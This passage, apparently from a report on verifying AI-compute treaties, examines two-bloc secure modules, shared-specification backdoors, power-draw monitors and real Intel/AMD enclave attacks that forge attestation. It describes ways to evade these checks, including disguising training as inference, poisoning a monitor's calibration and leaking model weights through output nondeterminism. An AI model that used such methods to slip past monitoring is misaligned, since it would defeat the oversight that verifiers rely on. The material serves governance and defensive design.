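The proposal's other idea is that A builds the casings for B's chips and B builds the casings for A's. Each bloc has a strong incentive to make casings that the other can't open. A could leave itself a secret way into the casings it made, but the chips would be in B's buildings, where A's engineers can't touch them. Each device also needs only one casing, which makes cooling easier.

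The proposal rejects an exchange for the guarantee processor. If B's chips needed a regularly renewed licence to operate, for example, and A had made their guarantee processors, A could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and later use it to restrict the chips in ways B didn't expect. Someone usually has to be next to a casing to exploit a weakness in it, but a processor handles messages from outside, so its maker may be able to exploit a flaw remotely.

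The two ideas can be combined, and according to the proposal, different components will probably need different approaches. Two rival-built processors could sit inside a casing made by whichever bloc doesn't hold the chip. If bloc A holds the chip, bloc B's casing would protect the comparator from A's engineers. This seems more practical than nesting, although A would still have to check B's casing for a hidden way to trigger the tamper response.

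### Backdoors and accidental flaws

The two-bloc design protects better against backdoors than against accidental flaws. A's backdoor is of no use to B, so B has no reason to build the same one, and module B stops A from using it. This works even if nobody finds the backdoor, which matters because backdoors can be extremely hard to find. Cankaya and colleagues mention backdoors made by altering the doping (the trace chemicals that make transistors work) or by swapping one piece of silicon for another during packaging.

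*A Touch of Evil* (2017) applied the same principle to cryptographic hardware. Its design, Myst, builds a secure device from untrusted components and is meant to stay secure if at least one is sound, even if nobody knows which. It can also stay secure if adversaries have compromised every component, as long as they don't collude. Two rival blocs are a natural example of such adversaries.

Rivalry between the builders does not prevent accidental flaws, especially those in the shared specification. If the specification omits some unusual way of sending data to the chip, both modules may ignore data sent that way, and the comparator will detect no mismatch. A prover that discovers the gap can defeat both modules at once.

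The specification is also a good place to hide a backdoor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. If both blocs followed a weakened standard, they would build the same weakness into both modules.

The blocs can build their processors separately, but they still have to agree on a specification for what the processors should do. The best protection is for each side to justify every choice in the specification, so that a choice without a good reason stands out. This requires the kind of close cooperation the two-bloc design was meant to avoid.

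Inspecting finished chips can reveal only some backdoors. The proposal is to examine a random sample of about one device in a thousand, partly by imaging the chip and comparing it with the approved design. If someone slipped in 1,000 altered chips, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But it would miss a backdoor in the approved design itself, because every chip would match that design.

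Many copies of one module give a different kind of protection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a very large number of small security blocks within the AI chip to check that the chip has a valid licence. An attacker would struggle to physically disable them all. But blocks that share a design also share its flaws and backdoors, though the paper describes variants that a designer could add.

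### Third countries and a third bloc

Countries outside both blocs would probably use these chips too. According to the proposal, they could trust the device as long as they trust the two blocs not to collude, since each module prevents the use of backdoors in the other. But collusion is plausible, because the two leading AI powers might share an interest in watching or restricting everyone else, even if they disagree about most other things.

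Either bloc could sabotage a third country without the other's help, by making its own module disagree so that the country's chips lock. That country couldn't retaliate in kind, because it built neither module.

According to the proposal, the scheme is most feasible with a small number of blocs, ideally two, whose members trust one another. A third bloc would want its own processor, and perhaps its own casing, in every device. If all three processors had to agree, the third bloc could also lock every chip, and there would be another source of accidental mismatches. Costs would rise too, though the proposal describes an increase in overhead from, say, 5% to 10% for a second set of parts as bearable.

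### A design without a shared comparator

Nobody appears to have published a prototype of the two-bloc processor. The closest recent design is the Secure Gateway Device by Cankaya and colleagues, which works on the links between a data centre and the outside world rather than on each chip. It contains no processor that both sides have to trust.

The device records a fingerprint, or hash, of the data that enters or leaves. The verifier keeps the hashes and the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier can pick a hash and require the prover to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work to see whether it produces the same result. The verifier only needs to check a sample. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

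Each side worries about a different leak. The verifier worries that the prover will smuggle out the results of secret work, for instance in unused parts of data packets or in the packets' timing. To prevent this, one part of the device releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the free fields in each one, using numbers from the coin-flip protocol where the values must be unpredictable.

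The prover worries that the verifier's hashing equipment will send more than hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The prover can then recompute the hashes and confirm that they match. The prover also controls when the hashes are sent, so that nobody can hide a message in their timing. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the prover hasn't changed the hashes.

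Here each side makes the comparison on its own equipment. The shared parts are mostly glass, which is far easier to inspect than a processor. The drawback is that the design only reveals a discrepancy without locking anything, and the parties have to settle the dispute themselves.

The design also has large gaps. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second but haven't demonstrated it in hardware. It assumes that inspectors can rule out every other way for signals to leave the building, including by radio and over the power lines.

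Even the approved links can leak, because AI models don't always give exactly the same output when rerun, and a prover can hide information in the differences. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

### An enclave and a monitor

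The second module could instead measure something different from the first. A treaty might combine the AI chip's existing enclave with a simple monitor that records network traffic or power draw. Baker and colleagues treat on-chip security features, network taps and physical sensors as largely independent layers of verification, and note that some taps and sensors could be retrofitted to chips already in use. The monitor needn't follow the enclave's specification, so the two modules avoid one source of shared mistakes.

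Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested power monitoring in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of current readings. The operator can fake readings from a chip's own sensors, because they pass through the operator's software, but can't fake readings from a probe the verifier owns.

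They then tried to disguise training as inference. The most effective disguise, called diluted LoRA, mixed ordinary inference with occasional updates to a small set of added weights. The classifier detected this only 48–88% of the time when it hadn't been trained on it. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28–69%.

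Kimpson (2026) took a different approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The monitor learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so the verifier doesn't need to anticipate the prover's tricks. Over a day of testing on one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a small model of 168 million parameters and a prover that didn't adapt its methods to the monitor.

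A power monitor is much worse at showing how much work a chip did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy an Nvidia A100 uses per operation and found that it varied about 25-fold depending on the number format and the data. A prover can declare operations that use a lot of energy, run ones that use less, and use the difference for hidden work.

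In the worst case for the verifier, the declared work fills 42% of the chip's time, and the prover uses the other 58% for hidden work in a format that runs twice as fast. A power meter alone can't rule this out, so the upper bound on hidden work is 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. One constructed schedule hides at least 0.41 times that capacity. If the verifier has much more information and can rerun the declared work under known conditions, the upper bound falls to 0.059 times that capacity.

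The two kinds of pair therefore catch different things:

| Event | Two rival-built processors | Enclave and power monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The prover forges one processor's or the enclave's report | The reports differ | Alarm only if the chip's current doesn't fit the declared work |
| The shared specification overlooks a way to cheat | Probably no alarm | Alarm if the cheating changes the current |
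| The prover trains a model during declared inference | Both logs show it | Probably an alarm |
| The prover swaps a declared training run for a similar secret one | Both logs can show different code and data | Probably no alarm if the enclave's report is forged |
| One module develops a fault | The device locks | The chip can keep running while inspectors investigate |

The most serious gap is in detecting secret training runs. A monitor can often show that a chip was training a model, but it may not be able to distinguish two runs of the same size and structure, because they may draw almost the same current. A forger has to defeat both the enclave and the monitor if the treaty bans all training at a site, but if the treaty allows declared runs, the verifier depends mostly on the enclave to show which run took place.

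A network monitor may do better here. Petrie and Aarne note that each chip in a large training run may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, while the data passing between chips reveals much more about the whole computation. But a monitor on the data centre's outside links, like that of Cankaya and colleagues, can't directly detect secret work, though it can catch the results as they leave.

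The monitor itself must also be trusted. Kimpson found that a prover could defeat it by training a model while the verifier recorded examples of declared work. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold cut detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, with no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier would have to control what the chip runs during those recordings and guard the probe afterwards, in a building the prover owns.

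## Do independently designed systems fail independently?

The earlier figure of 1% for a forger's chance of beating a two-of-two rule assumed that the two modules fail independently. Nobody appears to have tested this on a pair of treaty modules. But software engineers tested a very similar assumption in the 1980s, when they hoped to make aircraft and reactor controls safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. All the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter accepts the majority answer. With only two programs, the system does something safe when they disagree, such as turning the signals red in a Swedish railway system.

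If the programs failed independently, two that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on one in a million, so engineers could build very reliable systems from ordinary programs.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, and they told the students not to discuss the work with each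 other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out mistakes they shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the 241 values in each output with those from a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

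But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. The number that independence would predict follows from the test statistic in the paper, z = 100.51. This is the gap between the observed count and the expected count, μ, divided by the standard deviation. For rare events the standard deviation is very close to √μ, so

(1,255 − μ) / √μ = 100.51

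Solving for μ gives √μ ≈ 11.23, so independence predicts about 126 joint failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates 127 from the programs' individual failure counts. Joint failures were about ten times as common as independence predicts, while chance alone would typically move the count by about 11.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the code, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. One shared fault was in how programs checked whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end of the line. More than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. As a result, one program failed on 231 tests and another failed on 37, all of which were among the 231. If the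 two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.01.

A treaty would use one pair of modules, so the results for individual pairs matter more than the total. Virginia's program 8 failed on 323 tests, and Irvine's program 20 failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Adding program 20 as a check on program 8 would not have helped. Six Virginia programs failed at least once, and for three of them, at least one Irvine program failed on all the same tests.

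### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism of Knight and Leveson's result came from Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. They said that the programmers had followed no proper development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that a program of a few hundred lines left little room for diversity. They also pointed to their own later experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control programs and made very few identical mistakes. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson found.

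Knight and Leveson answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs in the experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, so it was hard to call them shoddy. The students had done their own testing before the 200 tests, which were only an entry check. Some of the programmers were strangers 3,000 miles apart, yet all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. Inexperience didn't explain much either. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

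Knight and Leveson's best answer was that the UCLA group had never run the statistical test. The group had counted identical faults, but voting fails when programs fail on the same input, whatever the cause. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long, compared with six for the launch program, and it prescribed algorithms and data structures. Knight and Leveson argued that the resulting programs had practically identical designs, so comparing them would expose few faults. A NASA group that included one of the critics later ran the test on 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

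*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a follow-up study, examined the code behind each failure and showed why counting identical faults is misleading. In some cases several programmers had made equivalent mistakes. In others, seemingly unrelated mistakes caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases were hard to handle in several parts of the program. Programs that share a mistake can also fail mostly on different inputs. Four of the 27 programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers. This fault made each of their programs fail at least 71 times, but two or more of them failed together because of it on only eight tests.

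So auditors who compare two security modules and find no flaw in common haven't shown that the modules will fail separately.

The launch program may still overstate the problem. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop 1995) describes an effect called error masking. Suppose that two modules each raise an alarm if any of several checks finds a violation. A mistake in one check has no effect while another check is raising the alarm. It affects the module's output only when the other checks find nothing, which happens at the same times in both modules. If this is a tenth of the time, and each module has a hidden mistake with probability *e*, then each module visibly fails with probability *e*/10, and both fail together with probability *e*²/10. That is ten times the *e*²/100 that independent failures would give, even though the hidden mistakes are unrelated. The launch program combines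 many conditions this way, and Bishop suggests that it could be close to a worst case for masking.

Later experiments used tasks with little masking and still found that failures were dependent. In the NASA experiment, voting among three programs reduced the failure rate only about fourfold on average, compared with a single program. In a flight-control experiment involving the avionics company Rockwell, the improvement was about 13-fold, largely because the programs were of higher quality and shared fewer faults.

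Bishop also found that the specification was the main source of shared faults in most of the early experiments. In one German experiment on reactor software, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that remained after testing did. This is a problem for the two-bloc design, because careful testing of each module would tend to leave the faults that both take from their common specification.

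### Programs written by language models

Language models have made such experiments much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five coding tools, and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million tests.

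Twenty-seven of these programs never failed, but the others often failed together. Two or more programs failed on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The gap was far wider within a single language. Two or more of the 13 Pascal programs failed on 419 tests, compared with an expected 2.7. In 121 of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests.

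Most of the failures came from another geometric mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, but a circle only as wide as the distance between the two outer points will contain all three. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

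Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. This was mostly because good programs outvoted the occasional very bad one. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times, but at the 95th percentile the number fell only from 429 to 419. Voting couldn't remove the mistake that many programs shared. Picking a good program mattered more than picking a different one, since none of the 11 programs that OpenAI's Codex tool got through the entry tests ever failed.

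The pattern extends beyond one old specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, then discarded programs that failed basic tests. Among the remaining programs, 66% of pairs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. This rose to 72% for edge cases, the inputs at the limits of what the specification allows, which is where an attacker would look.

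Majority voting among five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five programs, the figure was only 24%. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages, and prompting a model to be unconventional made almost no difference.

Stronger models have since replaced those used in both experiments, so the failure rates are out of date, though it's less clear that the correlation between failures is. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but several programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together. If two rival blocs both used language models to write their firmware, using different models would help, though models from different companies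 may have been trained on much of the same code.

### Why failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. They illustrate it with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would predict two tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is

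0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26

Neither coin affects the other. The extra 1% arises because the same condition applies to both.

For programs, the condition is the input. Of all the programmers who might have done the job, let θ(*x*) be the proportion whose programs would fail on input *x*, which measures how difficult that input is. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Real problems have easy and hard parts, so on average, separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

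The effect is much larger when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee give an illustrative case in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. A typical program then fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about four inputs in 100 million, but in this case they both fail on about six in a million, nearly 150 times as many. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but in this case it takes 17.

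This result holds on average, so a particular pair may never fail together, and many pairs in the launch experiment never did. It also assumes both programs come from the same pool of programmers using the same methods. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in 1989. If two teams work in different ways, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other, and the programs can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

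Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this theory to attacks. Their example was a pair of systems for detecting intruders on a network, but the mathematics also fits two security modules. Let θA(*x*) be the probability that module A fails against a particular attack *x*, and θB(*x*) the same for module B. For one fully specified attack, assume that the two outcomes are independent, so both modules fail with probability θA(*x*) × θB(*x*). The verifier doesn't know which attack is coming, so it averages over all of them, weighting each by its probability P(*x*):

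P(both fail) = Σ P(*x*) θA(*x*) θB(*x*)

Write QA and QB for each module's average probability of failure. The covariance of θA and θB is by definition the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or

cov(θA, θB) = Σ P(*x*) θA(*x*) θB(*x*) − QA·QB

Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = QA·QB + cov(θA, θB)

The first term is the result if the modules fail independently. The covariance is positive if the attacks that tend to beat A also tend to beat B, and negative if they tend to fail against B. If both modules have the same θ, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's result. A verifier therefore can't choose a good pair just by taking the two modules that rank best individually.

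Negative covariance has been measured in practice. Bishop describes reactor-protection programs in which some pairs of faults coincided far less often than independence predicts. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two could never be wrong at the same time.

### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

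Designers can try to lower the covariance in different ways, and Littlewood and Strigini distinguish them by how much the designers control. One way is separation, which means keeping the modules away from shared causes of failure, for instance by using teams that don't communicate and separate power supplies. At best, separation can be expected to achieve independence, and any influence that still reaches both modules will raise the correlation. Two blocs that distrust each other are very good at separation, except that they share a specification.

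Forced diversity goes further by making the teams work differently. A treaty could require two different encryption methods, for example, or chips from different factories. Something that affects both modules may then affect each differently. Littlewood and Miller analysed this situation, in which the modules' failures can be negatively correlated, but there is no good guide to how much a given difference will help.

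With tailored diversity, the designers know each module's weaknesses and choose a second module that is strong where the first is weak. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of pairing hardware parts that are most reliable at different temperatures. Pairing an enclave with a power monitor is closer to this than pairing two processors built by rivals, because a stolen attestation key doesn't change the current flowing into the chip.

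Whether two modules count as diverse also depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers around the world that direct internet traffic. A fire or a bomb would have to strike 13 times to disable them all, and guessing a separate password for each would take 13 times the effort. But if all the servers had the same hidden flaw, an attacker who used it to get into one could get into the other 12 with hardly any extra work.

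### An example with two types of attack

Suppose a quarter of a prover's attempts are physical attacks and the rest exploit flaws in a particular design. Module A fails against 40% of the physical attacks and 10% of the design-specific ones, so its average probability of failure is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175. Assume for now that the modules fail independently within each type of attack.

If the second module has the same strengths and weaknesses, an attempt defeats both with probability

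0.25 × 0.4² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.0475

Squaring the average gives 0.0306, which is too optimistic by about a third. This is because an attack that has beaten module A is more likely than usual to be physical, and physical attacks are also good at beating the second module.

Now suppose that the second module is tailored to resist physical attack, perhaps with a much better casing, but has less mature firmware. It falls to 2% of physical attacks and 20% of design-specific ones. The joint probability is

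0.25 × 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.017

This module is only slightly better than A on average, at 0.155, which accounts for about a tenth of the improvement from 0.0475 to 0.017. The rest comes from the covariance falling from 0.017 to −0.010.

A treaty's prover would use whichever type of attack works best, rather than choosing at random. Against A alone, that is a physical attack, which succeeds with probability 0.4. A physical attack is also best against the similar pair, where it succeeds with probability 0.16. Against the tailored pair, a physical attack succeeds with probability only 0.008, so the prover would switch to a design-specific attack, which succeeds with probability 0.02.

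That last figure assumes the prover uses the same type of attack on both modules. This is reasonable for a single event that reaches both, such as a disturbance in a shared power supply. But a prover with plenty of time could attack A physically and look for a firmware flaw in the other module. Its chance of success would then be 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, if the two efforts are independent. That is half the risk for the similar pair, rather than one-eighth.

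Failures within each type may not be independent either. If both modules encrypt memory in the same way, a physical attack that beats one will probably beat the other. Littlewood and Strigini give an upper limit on the probability that both fail. It holds however strong the dependence is, because two modules can't both fail more often than the stronger one does. For the similar pair this limit is 0.175, no better than A alone. For the tailored pair it is 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.08.

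| Assumption | A alone | Similar pair | Tailored pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed attacks, independent within each type | 0.175 | 0.0475 | 0.017 |
| Mixed attacks, worst possible dependence within each type | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.08 |
| Prover uses the best single type against both modules | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Prover uses the best type against each module | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The tailored pair does better in every row, even though its second module is twice as vulnerable as A to design-specific attacks.

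### Does probability apply to a deliberate attack?

Some security engineers object to this kind of calculation because attackers choose what to do rather than acting at random, and a flaw that works once will work every time. Software engineers once made a similar objection to assigning probabilities to software failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reply in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a fault can be deterministic while its failures remain unpredictable, since nobody knows which inputs will arrive next. Littlewood and Strigini extend the argument to attacks. The attacker knows its own plan but is unsure about the system, and the defender is unsure about the attacker. A probability can express how strongly the defender believes that an attack will succeed, even if the attack happens only once.

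This seems right, but it leaves open where a treaty's designers would get the numbers. Littlewood and Strigini accept that extrapolating from past statistics is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. They also note that the pattern changes once an attacker finds a hole, because the attacker may then exploit it intensively until somebody closes it. The model therefore describes the first break much better than the exploitation that follows.

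The calculations are still useful for comparing designs, since a comparison can hold over a wide range of guesses. In the example with mixed attacks, the tailored pair beats the similar pair as long as more than about 6% of attempts are physical, so the parties could disagree widely about that percentage and still agree on which pair to build. They should be much more reluctant to write a figure like 0.017 into a treaty.

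Testing can't easily supply a trustworthy figure either. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If they fail independently, a majority vote among them fails in a given hour with a probability of about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the probability could be as high as about one in 100. To find out, testers would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program claimed to be equally reliable. For the most demanding aircraft standards, this would take more than a million years on one machine. A treaty could tolerate a far higher failure rate, but its designers can't observe thousands of attempts by a state's best engineers to defeat the modules.

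Random tests also don't account for an attacker who searches for an input that defeats both modules and then uses it repeatedly. If the attacker can find such an input, its rarity hardly matters. The launch experiment gives some idea of how often one exists. Knight and Leveson published the joint failures for all 162 pairs with one program from each university, and 36 of those pairs failed together at least once. Nine of the 36 did so on only one of the million tests. Those nine pairs were very reliable by the usual standards, but a prover that found the one bad input could have used it to defeat both programs every time.

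## Which attacks on enclaves have worked across vendors?

Attacks on commercial enclaves are better evidence about treaty modules than student programs are. Since September 2025, researchers have published three physical attacks that worked on both Intel and AMD products. But most of the software attacks from the same period worked on only one company's products.

Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, has a version for large servers called Scalable SGX. Its newer technology, TDX, protects whole virtual machines (simulated computers, many of which can share one server). AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. Both companies designed these products to keep out the server's operator, even one who controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines.

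### Attacks on the link to memory

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a gap in the way processors encrypt an enclave's data in memory. The processor can check that the data is properly encrypted, but not that it is current. If a record-keeping program replaces "under the limit" with "over the limit" and the new entry never reaches memory, the old entry still decrypts correctly and the processor accepts it.

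DDRop is a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module and drops chosen writes. The parts cost $159 per device, not counting assembly or research. Someone with physical access to the server can install it in minutes, and the rest of the attack needs only control of the server's software. A prover would have both kinds of access. Parts for 1,000 servers would cost $159,000, about as much as five Nvidia H100s at the price quoted earlier.

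The attack works against TDX, Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers also forged attestation without stealing a key. They ran their own virtual machine, and Intel's firmware issued a valid report describing a different, trusted one. TDX's optional, stronger memory protection doesn't prevent this forgery.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that Intel's and AMD's designs both omit the check for current data so that they can cover the large memory of a cloud server. The two companies could make the same compromise without copying each other because they faced the same hard problem, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict.

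TEE.fail, from October 2025, reads memory traffic instead of changing it. It relies on the repeated patterns in encrypted memory described earlier, and CyberInsider puts the equipment at under $1,000. The researchers extracted keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). They then used stolen keys to get past Nvidia's GPU protections, which let them run AI work without any enclave while still passing attestation.

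The attackers got the keys from the processors, not from Nvidia's chips. Breaking one company's product was enough to defeat a claim that carried two companies' signatures, which is the weakness of chaining in practice.

The third attack, Battering RAM, works only on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. It uses a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place. The device redirects memory addresses, which lets an attacker corrupt protected data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack affects SGX and SEV-SNP. DDR5 memory blocks it, but DDRop got around that obstacle about a year later.

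Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope, and AMD's document announces no plans for a fix. AMD also declined to fix the weakness described in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a report from a team that included one of Battering RAM's researchers. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it.

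That may suit guarded cloud data centres, but under a treaty it leaves open the attacks for which the prover is best placed.

### Attacks on one company's products

*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack on AMD chips. When a server starts, a security processor inside the chip sets up a table recording who may use each part of memory. An attacker can interfere with this process so that startup appears to succeed but leaves some protections switched off. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the startup firmware, along with an ordinary plug-in device such as a graphics card, but doesn't have to attach anything to the memory.

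In tests on one AMD server processor, the attack gave the team access to a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team also made a malicious virtual machine's signed report describe a harmless one. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 12 and planned to give server makers another update in December.

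Mior follows several related attacks on AMD. One of them, Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, can also forge attestation using only software (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists November and December 2025 updates for server processors.

Another attack in the series offers some of the best evidence for using a second design. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made AMD's security processor work from outdated data, and succeeded every time using only the hypervisor. Schlüter and Shinde say the attack doesn't apply to TDX or Arm's equivalent, because neither relies on a separate security processor as its root of trust. This difference in architecture would therefore have protected them from the attack even if nobody had known about the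 flaw.

SKYFALL, which ETH Zurich and Google researchers revealed in November 2026, also affects AMD processors. It lets a hypervisor read data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack needs only privileged software. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, although they made this easier by modifying the test machine to pause while the key was exposed. The attack doesn't forge AMD's attestation. AMD lists a fix for the processor's internal code, also dated August 12, and planned to send server makers an update in November.

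An attack like SKYFALL might let the prover steal the virtual TPM's signing key in the CNCF scheme described earlier. Attacks that read secrets could therefore matter under a treaty, even though the prover already owns its models.

Intel has had its own software flaws. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, report that a joint review by Google and Intel found one flaw that let the hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine, and four that leaked confidential memory from Intel's TDX firmware. Intel fixed all five. In August, Intel (2026) announced more TDX flaws, which it rated high in severity, and released updates for them. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counts more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software.

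Attacks on SGX go back further. In *SoK: SGX.Fail*, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues surveyed years of hardware attacks on SGX and then broke two commercial systems that used it. One was PowerDVD, a program for playing encrypted films, which accepted attestations from machines with known flaws. The researchers extracted attestation keys from such machines and built an emulator that could run enclaves outside SGX and still pass attestation. They needed only ordinary computers and published techniques.

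Their other target was the Secret network, a blockchain whose enclaves all shared one secret value. The researchers could decrypt the whole network's private data by extracting that value from a single server. Intel had repeatedly patched SGX, but motherboard makers took about 52 days to offer updates for half their products. The case is a warning against giving both treaty modules the same secret.

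Intel and AMD accept responsibility for attacks by a malicious hypervisor, so they usually fix flaws specific to one product, but they leave most attacks on the memory link unaddressed. Over time, an up-to-date Intel–AMD pair is therefore likely to have fewer separate weaknesses but keep the shared ones. The two modules' failures could become more correlated even as each module becomes more secure.

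### Which pairs would each weakness defeat?

Products from different companies can share weaknesses through published code as well as through similar hardware. MiTAC Computing, a server maker, lists a 2025 flaw in the reference code for TPM 2.0, the standard behind most current TPMs. An attacker could use the flaw to read data stored in TPMs built on that code. AMD believes its own firmware TPM is affected. A treaty that paired TPMs from two different companies might have ended up with the same flaw in both.

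The table sorts the findings by cause. It assumes a two-of-two rule in which both modules check the same claim and don't share keys.

| Cause | Finding | Pairs at risk from the same weakness | A pair that should avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted memory shows repeated patterns | TEE.fail | Any two of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP and a monitor that keeps secrets on its own chip |
| Encrypted memory doesn't prove that data is current | DDRop | Any two of TDX, Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP, though the team forged reports only on TDX | TDX and a monitor that keeps secrets on its own chip |
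| An attacker can redirect memory addresses | Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP, both with DDR4 | TDX with DDR5 and SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
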